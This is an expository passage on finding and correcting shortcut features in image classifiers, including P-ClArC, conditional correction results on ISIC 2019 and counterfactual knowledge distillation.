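A user can also combine the approaches. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) start with a few examples of a shortcut, which can come from a label-free search. They fit a concept direction to these examples, rank the remaining images by how strongly each one matches it, and have a person check the top of the list. The corrected labels give a better direction, and they can repeat the process. This saves a lot of labelling, but it can't help with a shortcut that the first search missed.

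### When the shortcut is also real evidence

Removing a component can harm the model if the component also carries legitimate evidence. Channel 361 helps VGG16 recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web as well as watermarks. Achtibat and colleagues therefore advise against deleting it and suggest correcting only the affected classes. The carton correction does this because it changes only the carton score, but it could still remove real evidence for cartons if the watermark component contains any.

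Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured the harm for shortcuts represented by labelled directions. They started with a method called P-ClArC, which removes a shortcut by resetting the activations along its direction $v$ to their average value in images without the shortcut:

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top(a - \bar a_{\text{clean}})$$

For example, a clean image with activations $(5, 0)$ has a value of 3 along the watermark direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the average is zero, the correction changes the image's activations to $(3.2, -2.4)$. A class score that depends only on the first neuron then falls from 5 to 3.2, even though the image has no watermark.

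Bareeva and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on ISIC 2019. The direction for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for diagnosis. They removed the directions for reflections, band-aids and skin markers, and measured accuracy on images without these artifacts. They also tried making the correction only when a detector found the artifact and the network predicted a class associated with it.

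| Network | No correction | Correction on every image | Conditional correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

The conditional version avoided nearly all the harm, but it sometimes failed to make a needed correction. When Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every test image, VGG16's accuracy was 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with correction on every image, and only 27.4% with the conditional version. Using only the predicted class, without the artifact detector, raised the conditional version's accuracy to 47.7%. For the other two networks, correcting every image reduced accuracy even on these images, so no single setting was best for all three networks.

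Choosing a setting requires test images in which the shortcut and the class disagree, such as melanomas with band-aids. Chormai and colleagues could make as many as they wanted by pasting watermarks, but medical data may contain very few. Delzer and Bender compared correction methods when such images were scarce and found that they could not reliably choose between models or tune their settings. The shortage is a particular problem for DFR, which needs equal numbers of images from every combination of class and shortcut, so the rarest combination limits the size of the training set.

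Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others in the comparison, but the most consistent one, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, didn't split explanations into components. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, then a person or a more reliable model checks whether the true class has changed. If only the shortcut has changed, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label. The method can therefore create the rare combinations that the other corrections need.
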